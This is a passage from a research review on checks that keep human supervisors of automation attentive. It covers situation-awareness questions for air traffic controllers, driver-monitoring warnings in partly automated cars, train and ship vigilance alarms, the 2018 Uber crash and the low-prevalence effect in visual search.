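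Participants rated their workload from 0 to 100 every two minutes. The ratings rose sharply when participants took over, but less so after the harder questions, and the difference was clearest when the failure came late. Their control of the traffic did not clearly improve. The type of question made no significant difference to how close aircraft came to each other, how long a collision alert was active or how many instructions participants gave. Nobody let two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other, so the harder questions could not have reduced the most serious kind of error.

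The workload result is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues found that the two sets of questions produced different workload ratings at eight minutes, about a minute after the failure, with a p-value of 0.035. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one comparison in 29, and the experiment made many comparisons on only eight people.

A more basic problem is that every participant got questions throughout, so the experiment can't show that asking is better than not asking. Suppose that taking over raises workload by 30 points after the harder questions and by 40 after the simpler ones, which makes the harder questions look helpful. If workload also rises by 30 points for someone who has watched undisturbed, the harder questions have had no effect and the simpler ones have done harm. If it rises by 50 points for the undisturbed watcher, both sets have helped. Kim and colleagues'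 results fit either case.

Because of the alarm, participants also had to take over but never had to notice for themselves that anything was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a question makes a silent failure easier or harder to catch. The experiment put the questions at a disadvantage in one way: the simulation ran at twice normal speed, so the traffic moved on by a minute in the 30 seconds that a question was open.

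Participants trusted the software less if they had an early failure first. These participants also found the questions more useful and tried harder to answer them, but the questions annoyed them more. Kim and colleagues think they had trouble dividing their attention between the questions and the traffic. If so, questions may distract supervisors most when they have just learned that they need to watch.

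Kim and colleagues came to think the tool might suit training better than live control. A trainee can look away from simulated traffic without endangering anyone, and the questions could direct her to important information while the software demonstrates the job. They also pointed out that answering questions gave participants no practice in steering aircraft and did not help them understand how the software made its decisions.

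### Freezing the traffic or asking while it moves

Researchers have used similar questions to measure awareness for decades, and some have tested whether the questions disturb people's work. One of the two main methods is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The operator answers from memory, the experimenter compares the answers with the true situation, and the simulation resumes.

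In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while they keep working with their displays visible. In air traffic studies, an assessor phones the controller, who can wait for a free moment to pick up. The time she takes to pick up indicates her workload. Once she has heard the question, her response time indicates her awareness, because a controller who knows the traffic either remembers the answer or knows where to find it.

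Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, bring together 14 reviews of such methods.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the work | It stops | It continues |
| Can the operator look up the answer? | No | Yes |
| Can she postpone the question? | No | Yes |
| Studies that detected an expected difference in awareness | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

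The last row counts against using situation questions as a monitoring check. Like SPAM questions, they would have to be asked while the work continues, because nobody can freeze real aircraft while a controller thinks. The figures suggest that the harm comes mainly from having to answer during the work. If it came mainly from the interruption, stopping the work to ask questions should also disturb it.

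The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Moens and colleagues report that the reviews disagree. Some judged SAGAT intrusive, and one described a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive. Eleven studies are also too few to rule out occasional harm. If freezing the work did detectable harm in one study in five, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding no harm in any of the 11. Endsley, who devised SAGAT, is also a leading reviewer of it, and compared it with SPAM in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021).

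In a 2012 experiment by Pierce, live questions harmed people's performance at air traffic control for a short time after each question. Opponents predict this pattern if the problem is interruption rather than fatigue. The way a question is delivered may also matter. Instructors who tried SPAM in simulated critical care found that telephone calls tended to break the flow of the exercise. Questions asked in person did not, but trainees had trouble telling them apart from the rest of the conversation.

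None of these studies were designed to make people more aware. The table counts only harm, so it would not distinguish a study in which questions improved performance from one in which they made no difference. Participants in such studies are also often busy doing the task themselves, and may benefit less from a question than a supervisor who has had nothing to do for an hour.

Even if questions build awareness, only part of the gain is likely to carry over to performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. If, for example, the correlation were 0.3 and awareness directly caused the better performance, a question that raised awareness by half a standard deviation would improve performance by 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment with eight people would almost certainly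 miss an effect that small. Kim and colleagues' null results on safety are therefore compatible with a small benefit.

### Interruptions that have nothing to do with the traffic

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, tested interruptions directly. In their first experiment, 44 new graduates in air traffic control guided simulated aircraft to land while keeping them safely apart. Half of them got a phone call as the third aircraft was lining up to land. The caller asked them to tell the experimenter about a scheduling problem, which took about 15 seconds. The others landed all five aircraft without interruption.

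Participants then rated their own awareness. Those who had taken the call averaged 73 and the others averaged 86, a large and statistically significant difference.

But the rating scale makes that result hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their understanding of the situation, the demand on their attention and how much attention they had available. The formula is:

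Awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a controller rates her understanding at 60, demand at 25 and supply at 50, which gives a score of 85. If a phone call raises demand to 38 and changes nothing else, her score falls to 72, even though she understands the traffic as well as before. A drop like the one in the experiment could therefore reflect nothing more than the extra work of taking a phone call.

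Moens and colleagues describe the same weakness. SART scores tend to rise or fall with workload and confidence, and most studies have found no significant correlation between these scores and answers to factual questions. People may also rate their awareness by how well the task turned out. Zhou and colleagues reasonably chose SART because freezing the simulation to ask questions would have interrupted the task. But they report no measure of how well participants controlled the aircraft, so their results cannot confirm that awareness fell.

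The second experiment tested whether the sense an interruption uses matters. Eighty graduates either did the landing task, which is mostly visual, or talked to a simulated pilot over the radio. Halfway through, they took the same kind of phone call or spent 15 seconds looking for faces hidden in a drawing of a tree. In the landing task, average ratings were about 72 after the call and 50 after the drawing. In the radio task, they were about 67 after the call and 75 after the drawing.

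The call lowered ratings more than the drawing did in the radio task, so the drawing's larger effect in the other task probably wasn't just because it was harder. The result fits Wickens's theory that tasks interfere most when they use the same kind of attention. It suggests that a written question beside a radar screen is a bad way to interrupt a controller.

Another experiment shows that self-ratings and performance can diverge. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, Ayala, Kearns and colleagues (2024) had 22 licensed pilots with fewer than 350 hours of experience fly a simulator with and without an extra task. For the extra task, the pilots heard a tone about every two seconds and pressed a button if it was high. They rated flying with the tones as more demanding on the SART, but they flew equally well and looked at the instruments and out of the windows in much the same way.

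Ayala and colleagues suggest that the pilots were skilled enough to have attention to spare. They had also told the pilots to put flying first, and the tones relied on hearing and required no thought about the flight. The experiment gives some reassurance about simple response checks but little about situation questions, which require people to look for information and interpret it.

Neither experiment used questions about the work itself, so Zhou and colleagues' results don't show that such questions lower awareness. A phone call about next week's schedule takes the controller's mind off the traffic, but a question about two converging aircraft might draw her attention to the most important thing on the screen.

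### Prompts for drivers with something else to do

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng compared drives with questions to drives without them. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes their two driving simulator experiments, with 24 people in each. Each person took six drives in a partly automated car and had to take over at some point in every drive. On some drives, the car beeped and showed a written question about driving, such as whether the vehicle behind was at a safe distance. On others, the questions were about everyday life, such as whether the driver had eaten breakfast. The rest had no questions.

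In the first experiment, people could choose whether to do something else while the car drove. They took over from the car best when they were asked questions about driving. NC State says everyday questions also helped compared with no questions, but the paper's abstract reports a benefit only for questions about driving.

Bai and Feng's result seems to contradict that of Mishler and Chen, whose drivers benefited from general-knowledge questions but not from questions about the road. The difference may come from what participants were doing between questions. Mishler and Chen's participants had nothing to do except watch the road, so a question about the speed limit could only take their eyes off the oncoming traffic. Bai and Feng's participants could do other things, so a question about the vehicle behind might bring their eyes back to the traffic. If this is right, the same question would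 help a driver who is looking at her phone but distract one who is already watching the road.

The two experiments also measured different things. Mishler and Chen counted the hazards that drivers noticed, while Bai and Feng assessed how well people monitored the road and took control of the car. Questions could make drivers readier to take control without making them better at spotting a vehicle that crosses the centre line.

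In Bai and Feng's second experiment, a new group of drivers could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. They took over less well than the first group, and asking them questions about their surroundings made almost no difference. The researchers think the anagrams left drivers too little attention for the road and that the money gave them a reason to return to the puzzles.

The anagrams were difficult and paid well, so the experiment can't show which of these made the questions ineffective. Shorter or simpler questions might work if the difficulty was responsible, but if it was the money, drivers may need an equally strong reason to watch the road. Either way, supporters of checks have cause to worry, because the questions failed with the drivers who most needed help.

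### Choosing the moment

Better timing might keep the benefit of a question while reducing the interruption. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (2002), Daniel McFarlane tested different ways of timing an interruption. Thirty-six people had to catch falling characters in a video game while a matching task kept interrupting them.

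With immediate interruption, the matching task appeared at once and the player had to deal with it. With negotiated interruption, the computer announced the task and the player chose when to start it. With mediated interruption, software estimated how busy the player was and waited for a quieter moment. With scheduled interruption, the tasks came at fixed times.

No method was best for everything. People generally played well when they could choose the moment to switch, but sometimes left the matching task waiting. When the computer forced them to switch immediately, they did the matching task promptly but made more mistakes overall. McFarlane's results favour letting people choose when to switch unless even a small delay in handling the interruption matters.

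A situation question can usually wait, so it seems sensible to let the controller postpone it, as SPAM already does. But Moens and colleagues note a drawback for measurement, since people can put off questions until they are less busy. The answers then mostly reflect what the controller knows in her easier moments, rather than when traffic is heavy. Deferral also suits a busy controller better than an inattentive one, who could use it to carry on daydreaming. A time limit would prevent that, and the controller's manager could still use the delay before she accepts a question to judge how busy she is.

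If the software waits for a natural break before asking a question, the controller doesn't have to choose the time. When she works manually, it could ask just after she hands an aircraft over to the next sector. But supervising automation involves few such breaks, and software can't detect when she finishes comparing two flight paths in her head.

A brief warning before each question should shorten the resumption lag, according to Altmann and Trafton's account. Zhou and colleagues suggest a related aid that they have not tested, in which controllers mark an impending conflict with a visual or audible reminder before an interruption.

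But returning to where she left off may be a mistake. Zhou and colleagues point out that a controller with several problems needs to deal with the most urgent one after an interruption, and that may have changed while she was away. A reminder about two aircraft could bring her back to them quickly but make her slower to notice a third. The time she takes to find the most urgent problem is what matters, and a measure of how fast she resumes the old task could miss it.

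A five-second warning before each question, at the rate Kim and colleagues used, would add three minutes an hour. The supervisor can keep watching the traffic during the warnings, so they may interfere little with her work, but asking fewer questions would save more time.

### A break-even calculation

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how many failures it causes the supervisor to miss and how many more it helps her catch at other times. The figures in the following example are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

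Suppose the controller normally misses 20% of silent failures. Each question occupies her for 15 seconds, 12 to answer it and 3 to recover. If a failure begins during those 15 seconds, she misses it 60% of the time. At 36 questions an hour, she spends 15% of her time on questions.

Out of 1,000 failures at random moments, 150 begin while a question occupies the supervisor, and she catches 60 of them. Without questions, she would have caught 120 of those 150 and 800 of all 1,000. To catch 800 with questions, she must catch 740 of the 850 failures that begin at other times, or 87.1%. The questions must therefore raise her detection rate at those times by 7.1 percentage points to break even.

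In general, if *n* is the number of questions per hour, *s* the seconds each takes and *r* the resumption lag in seconds, the share of time that questions occupy is:

f = n(s + r) / 3600

If *b* is her usual chance of missing a failure and *m* her chance of missing one that begins during a question or the lag after it, the gain in detection that she needs at other times is:

g = f(m − b) / (1 − f)

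| Questions per hour | Seconds per question, including lag | Share of time occupied | Detection needed at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.8% | 80.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.5% | 81.0% |
| 36 | 15 | 15% | 87.1% |
| 36 | 33 | 33% | 99.7% |

The bottom row shows the result if each question takes the full 30 seconds that Kim and colleagues allowed. The controller would then have to be almost perfect between questions to make up for the time she spends answering them. With two questions an hour, even a tiny improvement would be enough. The disruption rises at least in proportion to the number of questions, but the benefit probably doesn't, because someone who answered a question 100 seconds ago has had little time to lose track of the traffic.

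The result also depends heavily on how long a failure stays visible. If two aircraft are on course for a conflict in four minutes, a controller who looks away for 15 seconds to answer a question can still see the problem when she returns. Her chance of missing it should be close to normal unless the question made her forget something, so a very small gain would be enough to justify the questions. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane may have only a second or two to react, so a failure during a question could easily lead to a crash. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which would matter if questions made supervisors more willing to report problems.

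Mishler and Chen's results allow a rough check because they never asked a question while a hazard was on the screen, so their experiment measured the gain between questions without the losses during them. General-knowledge questions, asked about 11 times an hour, raised detection from 94.5% to 98.0%, a gain of 3.5 points. If each question occupied a driver for 15 seconds and she missed 60% of the hazards that began in that time, a gain of about 2.5 points would offset the losses, so these questions would be worth asking. Questions about the road produced no gain, so any hazard a driver missed because she was answering one would be a net loss.

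## Whether passing a check shows attention in cars, trains and ships

A supervisor has to at least look at the traffic to answer a question about it, but most checks in everyday use require much less. A driver nudges the steering wheel, or a train driver presses a button, and a timer restarts. Anyone relying on such a check has to infer attention from what the person's hands or, at best, eyes are doing.

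### From a timer to a forced stop

Response checks and gaze checks mostly work the same way. A timer runs until a sensor detects a sign that the supervisor is there. If none comes, the system gives a mild warning, then stronger ones, and finally stops the machine or sounds an alarm to call someone else. Designers make the first warning mild because a sudden loud alarm could annoy a driver or startle him into swerving.

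The 2020 Tesla Model 3 checked for attention by detecting a slight turning force on the steering wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes almost the same sequence of warnings that Cabrall and colleagues found in Tesla's earlier cars. In the first stage, which lasted up to about 15 seconds, the car silently displayed a small icon of grey hands, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. It then sounded tones, and a driver who still did nothing lost automatic steering for the rest of the trip, a penalty called a lockout.

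Subaru's DriverFocus uses an infrared camera above the central screen to track the driver's eyes and head (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025, *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*). When the system detects distraction, the car beeps three times and displays a message to keep eyes on the road. The system gives no warning while the turn signal is on or the car is reversing, because drivers then have good reason to look elsewhere.

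Trains have had such devices for much longer. The simplest is a dead man's pedal, which the driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. A vigilance device, or alerter, instead requires the driver to act from time to time, such as by moving the throttle, sounding the horn or pressing a reset button. If the driver does nothing, an alarm sounds, and if the driver ignores it, the brakes stop the train. US rules for newer locomotives set the interval in seconds at roughly 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph, the driver gets about 40 seconds, in which the train covers two-thirds of a mile.

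Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, a light flashes on a ship's bridge if the officer on watch does not reset the alarm system within a set time of between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer still does not respond, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds, and another sounds 15 seconds later where the captain or a second officer can hear it. The ship keeps its course throughout, so if the officer never responds, the alarms protect it only when someone else is free to come to the bridge.

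### Fourteen drivers learn the sequence

The best record of how people adapt to such a check comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers lent Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Mueller, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and her colleagues analysed video of the drivers from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it.

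The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the warnings during the silent first stage. The figures changed considerably over the month.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage warning | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
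| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time they spent on things unrelated to driving and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display each rose by 9 percentage points. Their lapses became shorter and more frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and used it to find "windows of opportunity" for other activities.

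Part of the fall in escalations may simply reflect drivers learning how the sensor worked, which is neither good nor bad for their attention to the road. In just over half of the first-stage warnings with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but presumably hadn't turned it enough for the sensor to register. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Some of the early escalations may therefore have come from drivers who didn't yet know that holding the wheel wasn't enough.

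Drivers could also pass the check easily without holding the steering wheel. They could stop a warning by turning a small scroll wheel, and did so 554 times. In 126 cases they moved the steering wheel with a knee or another body part. Where a driver was looking did not significantly predict whether a warning would escalate. However, only 30 escalations had video good enough for that analysis, so it could have missed a moderate link.

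When nearly everyone passes a check, a pass is weak evidence of attention. Suppose a driver is attentive 80% of the time, and stops the warning at the first stage 99% of the time when attentive and 95% of the time when not. After a pass, the chance that she is attentive rises from 80% to 80.7%. After a failure, it drops to 44%. A manager can therefore learn more from studying the failures than from a long run of passes.

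The warnings also took drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road and mirrors before a first-stage warning, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. During the warning, the share of time they spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%, while the share spent looking elsewhere inside the car barely changed. The silent icon therefore drew their eyes mainly from the road and hardly at all from their phones, probably because drivers looking at a phone didn't see it.

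The warnings took little time away from watching the road overall. A warning lasted about three seconds, so it reduced the time a driver spent looking at the road by roughly two-thirds of a second. If the warnings without usable video were similar, all the drivers together lost about 40 minutes in roughly 200 hours of driving. The lost time could still matter on a particular occasion, and a sound would have avoided most of it. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also found it hard to prove that his or her hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Autopilot.

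Losing the automation appears to have affected drivers more than the icon did, though only four drivers lost it. Sixteen warnings ended in a lockout, nine in the first week and one in the last. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Three of the four drivers tried to switch the system back on within about five minutes, in two cases after only two seconds.

### Hands on the wheel, attention elsewhere

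In a companion study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks, and measured how often they did visual-manual tasks such as using a phone, eating and grooming. The car's Pilot Assist system also steers, controls speed and warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, which split the drivers into three groups. The first update made the steering assistance drop out less often. The second added clearer icons and more urgent sounds to the warnings.

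| Group | Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before both updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B: better steering | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C: better steering, stronger warnings | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The percentages are the share of driving time people spent on such tasks. Group C had the strongest warnings and the most distraction, but the warnings may not have caused the distraction. The researchers recruited frequent highway drivers for this group, and the group's training stressed the benefits of the automation. Either difference could also explain the result.

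The rise in group B is also uncertain, because ten people used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in the second half of the month, and a few long meals at the wheel would be enough to produce it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did more of these tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, which is true of weeks three and four but not of the whole month. Over the month, group A spent about 11% of its time on them with Pilot Assist and 14% without, when the figures are weighted by hours.

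The Volvo figures clearly show that hands are a poor guide to attention. Drivers in group B had at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time. While using Pilot Assist, drivers in group C spent a third of their time on other tasks but had both hands off the wheel only 2% of the time. A perfect hands-on-wheel sensor would have passed them for nearly all the time they spent on other tasks. Some of that time was spent just holding a phone, which needn't take a driver's eyes off the road.

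IIHS's earlier announcement, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), gives corrected results for ten Volvo drivers, who were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. These are the same drivers as group A, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

### What a group without warnings would add

Every driver in the Tesla and Volvo studies received warnings, so neither study can show whether the warnings made drivers more or less attentive. People relax as they get used to a car, with or without a check. AAA Foundation (2023) reports that drivers using partial automation paid less attention to driving after six weeks of practice, at least on simpler roads.

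The rise in distraction that the studies found supports neither side in the dispute over checks. The warnings may have prevented a larger rise, or they may have taught people that it is safe to look away until the icon appears.

Mueller and colleagues also measured distraction only around warnings, not over whole trips. Their figures therefore don't include a driver who reads for ten seconds without triggering the timer.

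Carmakers are unlikely to let volunteers use public roads with the warnings switched off. Researchers could instead randomly assign drivers to a short or a long interval before the first warning, and record where they look throughout each trip. If drivers time their lapses to the check, those given the long interval should have longer lapses. An unpredictable interval would be harder to learn, and should shorten the lapses if Mueller and colleagues are right about the cause.

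### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a Swedish test-track study, suggests how much inattention an eye-tracking camera would still miss, though it ought to be a better check than a sensor in the wheel. Participants supervised a car that followed another car, steering and controlling its speed very reliably. A safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation. A researcher, also in the back, watched the participant on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road.

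After half an hour, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning. The reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 people tested (28%) drove into the object while looking at it.

The participants had some time to act. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the same 76 drives in more detail, reports that the object first came into view when it was about 11 seconds away, but the car in front then hid it until it was about three seconds away. The participants had also learned beforehand, most of them in a classroom session, that the automation might not handle objects in the lane. Yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the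 car to deal with the object.

People who have just hit something may explain themselves that way in hindsight, and participants rated their trust in the automation only after the event. But the video is consistent with their explanation. Drivers who crashed were generally later than the others at every step, from first looking surprised to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

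In Endsley's terms, these drivers perceived the obstacle but wrongly projected that the car would steer round it. A gaze camera measures something close to perception, the first level of situation awareness, but cannot measure projection, the third. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a similar gap between looking and acting. Automation made no consistent difference to how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but they began to respond later than when they drove manually.

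Keeping hands on the wheel made even less difference than keeping eyes on the road. Thirty of the 76 participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and were reminded if they let go for more than five seconds. They crashed about as often as the other 46, and Pipkorn and colleagues found that they reacted no sooner. With groups of that size, however, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference in crash rates of around 30 percentage points or more.

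All the participants received reminders when they looked away, so the study shows that reminders are not sufficient but can't show that they are useless. Without them, more people might have been looking elsewhere when the obstacle appeared. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis of the same drives, which found that low attention to the road ahead was the most common warning sign, present in 70% of those who crashed. Another sign was a slow response to reminders. A gaze check may therefore reveal more about a driver if it records how long she takes to look back, not just that she did.

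### Pilots who had other work to do

Airlines use a different arrangement, in which one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot must call out certain altitudes as the aircraft approaches them. Each callout works rather like a situation question with no prompt, because the pilot must remember to look, and observers can see a lapse when the pilot stays silent. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed 16 Boeing 747 pilots doing this in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours and knew that researchers were watching them. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%.

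Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking to air traffic control, speaking to the other pilot or operating equipment. This difference suggests that interruptions do harm, but the pilots were busy at fewer than one callout in five. If they had done as well then as at other times, they would still have missed about 18% of callouts, instead of 25%.

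Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 43% of the time when they had nothing else to do and 10% of the time when they were busy. Schooler told UC Santa Barbara (2015) that interruptions relieve the strain of long monitoring but also contributed to lapses.

The pilots were fairly good at choosing when to let their minds wander. During the approach to the airport, 84% of their off-task thoughts fell in the long gaps between assigned altitudes. During the earlier descent, when callouts came close together, pilots who reported off-task thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots who reported thinking about the flight. Mind-wandering is evidently less of a problem when a supervisor knows when she will next have to respond, but silent failures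 of automation come without warning.

Casner and Schooler didn't assign the interruptions at random. Pilots may have been busiest at moments when the flight was difficult anyway, and the interruptions were real work, not checks. The flights lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, so the absence of any decline over time is weak evidence about long watches. Casner and Schooler also acknowledge that repeatedly asking pilots about their thoughts may have reminded them of upcoming callouts. No pilots flew without these questions, so the study can't show whether they helped.

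### Pedals, buttons and empty bridges

The most extreme case of a false pass occurred near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in January 2003, when a train driver had a heart attack at the controls. His train had a dead man's pedal, which detected only whether something was pressing on it. It should have released when he collapsed, but the weight of his legs held it down. The train entered a curve far too fast and overturned, killing him and six passengers.

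A vigilance device that requires a button press every 40 seconds can't be defeated by a dead weight, but a drowsy or preoccupied person can still pass the check. Britain's railways have long had this problem with the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal at caution or stop. The driver has to press a button within a few seconds or the brakes come on. On a busy line, he may meet one caution signal after another, press the button each time and correctly carry on. A red signal sounds the same horn and requires the same button press, so his response doesn't show that he has noticed the signal is red.

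Drivers sometimes cancelled the horn out of habit and went on past the red signal. Britain later added equipment that brakes a train if it passes a protected signal at red, whether or not the driver has cancelled the horn. The habitual cancelling is real-world evidence that people learn to answer a repeated check without thinking. The evidence is imperfect because the horn also warns drivers about signals, and part of the trouble was that it sounded the same for caution and danger.

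Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the crews of two grounded ships had not switched on the bridge alarm. The cargo ship *Danio* ran aground on the Farne Islands, off north-east England, in March 2013 after the officer on watch fell asleep. The *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground on the west coast of Scotland in February 2015, with an officer on watch who had been drinking.

Those groundings are evidence that crews avoid the check when they can. Because the alarms were off, we can't tell from these cases whether officers would have answered them automatically. If the alarms had been on, they might well have woken a sleeping officer. A preoccupied officer who presses the button every few minutes and still fails to notice a rock is harder to identify from accident reports. Investigators also don't write reports about voyages on which an alarm woke the officer in time, so a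 collection of accidents will always make such devices look worse than they are.

### A test car in Arizona

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict where she was going. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test system.

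The supervisor spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. That person had to watch the road and also deal with the computer and record events of interest, which had been the second person's job.

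The safety board blamed the supervisor's distraction, Uber's weak oversight of its operators, and its failure to guard against complacency. A camera in the cabin had filmed her inattention throughout, but managers rarely looked at such recordings and nothing in the car reacted to them, so nobody used the video until after someone had died.

The supervisor's attention was on a programme on her phone that had nothing to do with her work, so the case does not prove that a supervisor with other duties will miss things. Her duties did give her a reason to look down at a screen, which would have made it harder for an observer to recognise a glance at the phone.

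The crash is stronger evidence for gaze checks. A system that sounds a warning after three and a half seconds of looking away would have left the operator two or three seconds to react, and would probably have gone off many times earlier in the trip. But the drivers in Victor's study also had about three seconds, and more than a quarter of them did not use that time well. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and added live monitoring of their attention.

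### New rules and annoyed drivers

Regulators have shifted from checking drivers' hands towards checking their eyes. In 2017, the European rules let a driver keep both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one, as Pipkorn and colleagues note. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not any automation is on. It must react when the driver has looked down and away from the road for about three and a half seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or about six seconds at lower speeds. Under a separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance, in force since 2024, a car that steers for the driver must monitor whether the driver is still engaged and escalate if not.

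US regulators have relied more on recalls. In December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The agency opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. IIHS also puts pressure on carmakers by publishing ratings. To score well, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and respond quickly with several kinds of alert. In the first round, in March 2024, 11 of 14 systems received the lowest rating, "poor", and none received the highest.

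These standards assume that drivers will put up with the warnings. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a driver-facing camera. Of those who had used the system, 97% had received at least one distraction warning in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Still, 70% of all respondents wanted the system in their next car, and only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings. Owners who had turned it off most often complained of too many warnings, followed by annoyance and distraction.

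Many owners also reported getting warnings while they were paying attention, most often when changing lanes. In 37% of these reports, the driver was adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which Cox and colleagues reasonably point out is distraction. The drowsiness warnings seem less accurate. Among people who had received one, 81% said it had come at least once when they weren't drowsy, and 12% said it had come when they were about to fall asleep. An unnecessary beep does much less harm than a driver asleep at motorway speed, so a high rate of false warnings may be acceptable here.

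Nineteen percent of users believed that a warning had helped them avoid a crash, but a driver who looks up and brakes can't know what would have happened without the warning. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were over 60. They may like or need the system more than other drivers do. They were also mostly describing ordinary driving, in which they had to steer for themselves.

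Crash records would be better evidence, and the European rule makes it possible to collect them. Where a model gained the distraction warning in 2026 and otherwise stayed the same, researchers could compare crashes per kilometre in cars built just before and just after the change. They would need to know how often drivers switch the warning off, since the rule allows drivers to do so for a single trip. They would also need to count crashes with the automation on separately, because a beep that brings a driver's eyes back to the road may be enough to prevent a crash when she is steering but not when she expects the car to steer.

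## Whether planted cases help supervisors find real faults

A planted case requires more of a supervisor than a button or camera check does, because she passes it only by noticing that something is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from people who search images for weapons or tumours. Like an air traffic controller whose software is reliable, they are looking for something that is rarely there.

### Why people miss what is rare

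In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one. They missed 30% when only one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. They have since found it in radiologists, airport screeners and people watching for road hazards.

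Misses can become much more common as targets get rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

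The leading explanation is that rarity affects how much evidence people need before they call something a target and how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "nothing there" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some misses happen because people have got used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. Letting people correct their last answer removes many misses in easy searches, but far fewer in hard ones.

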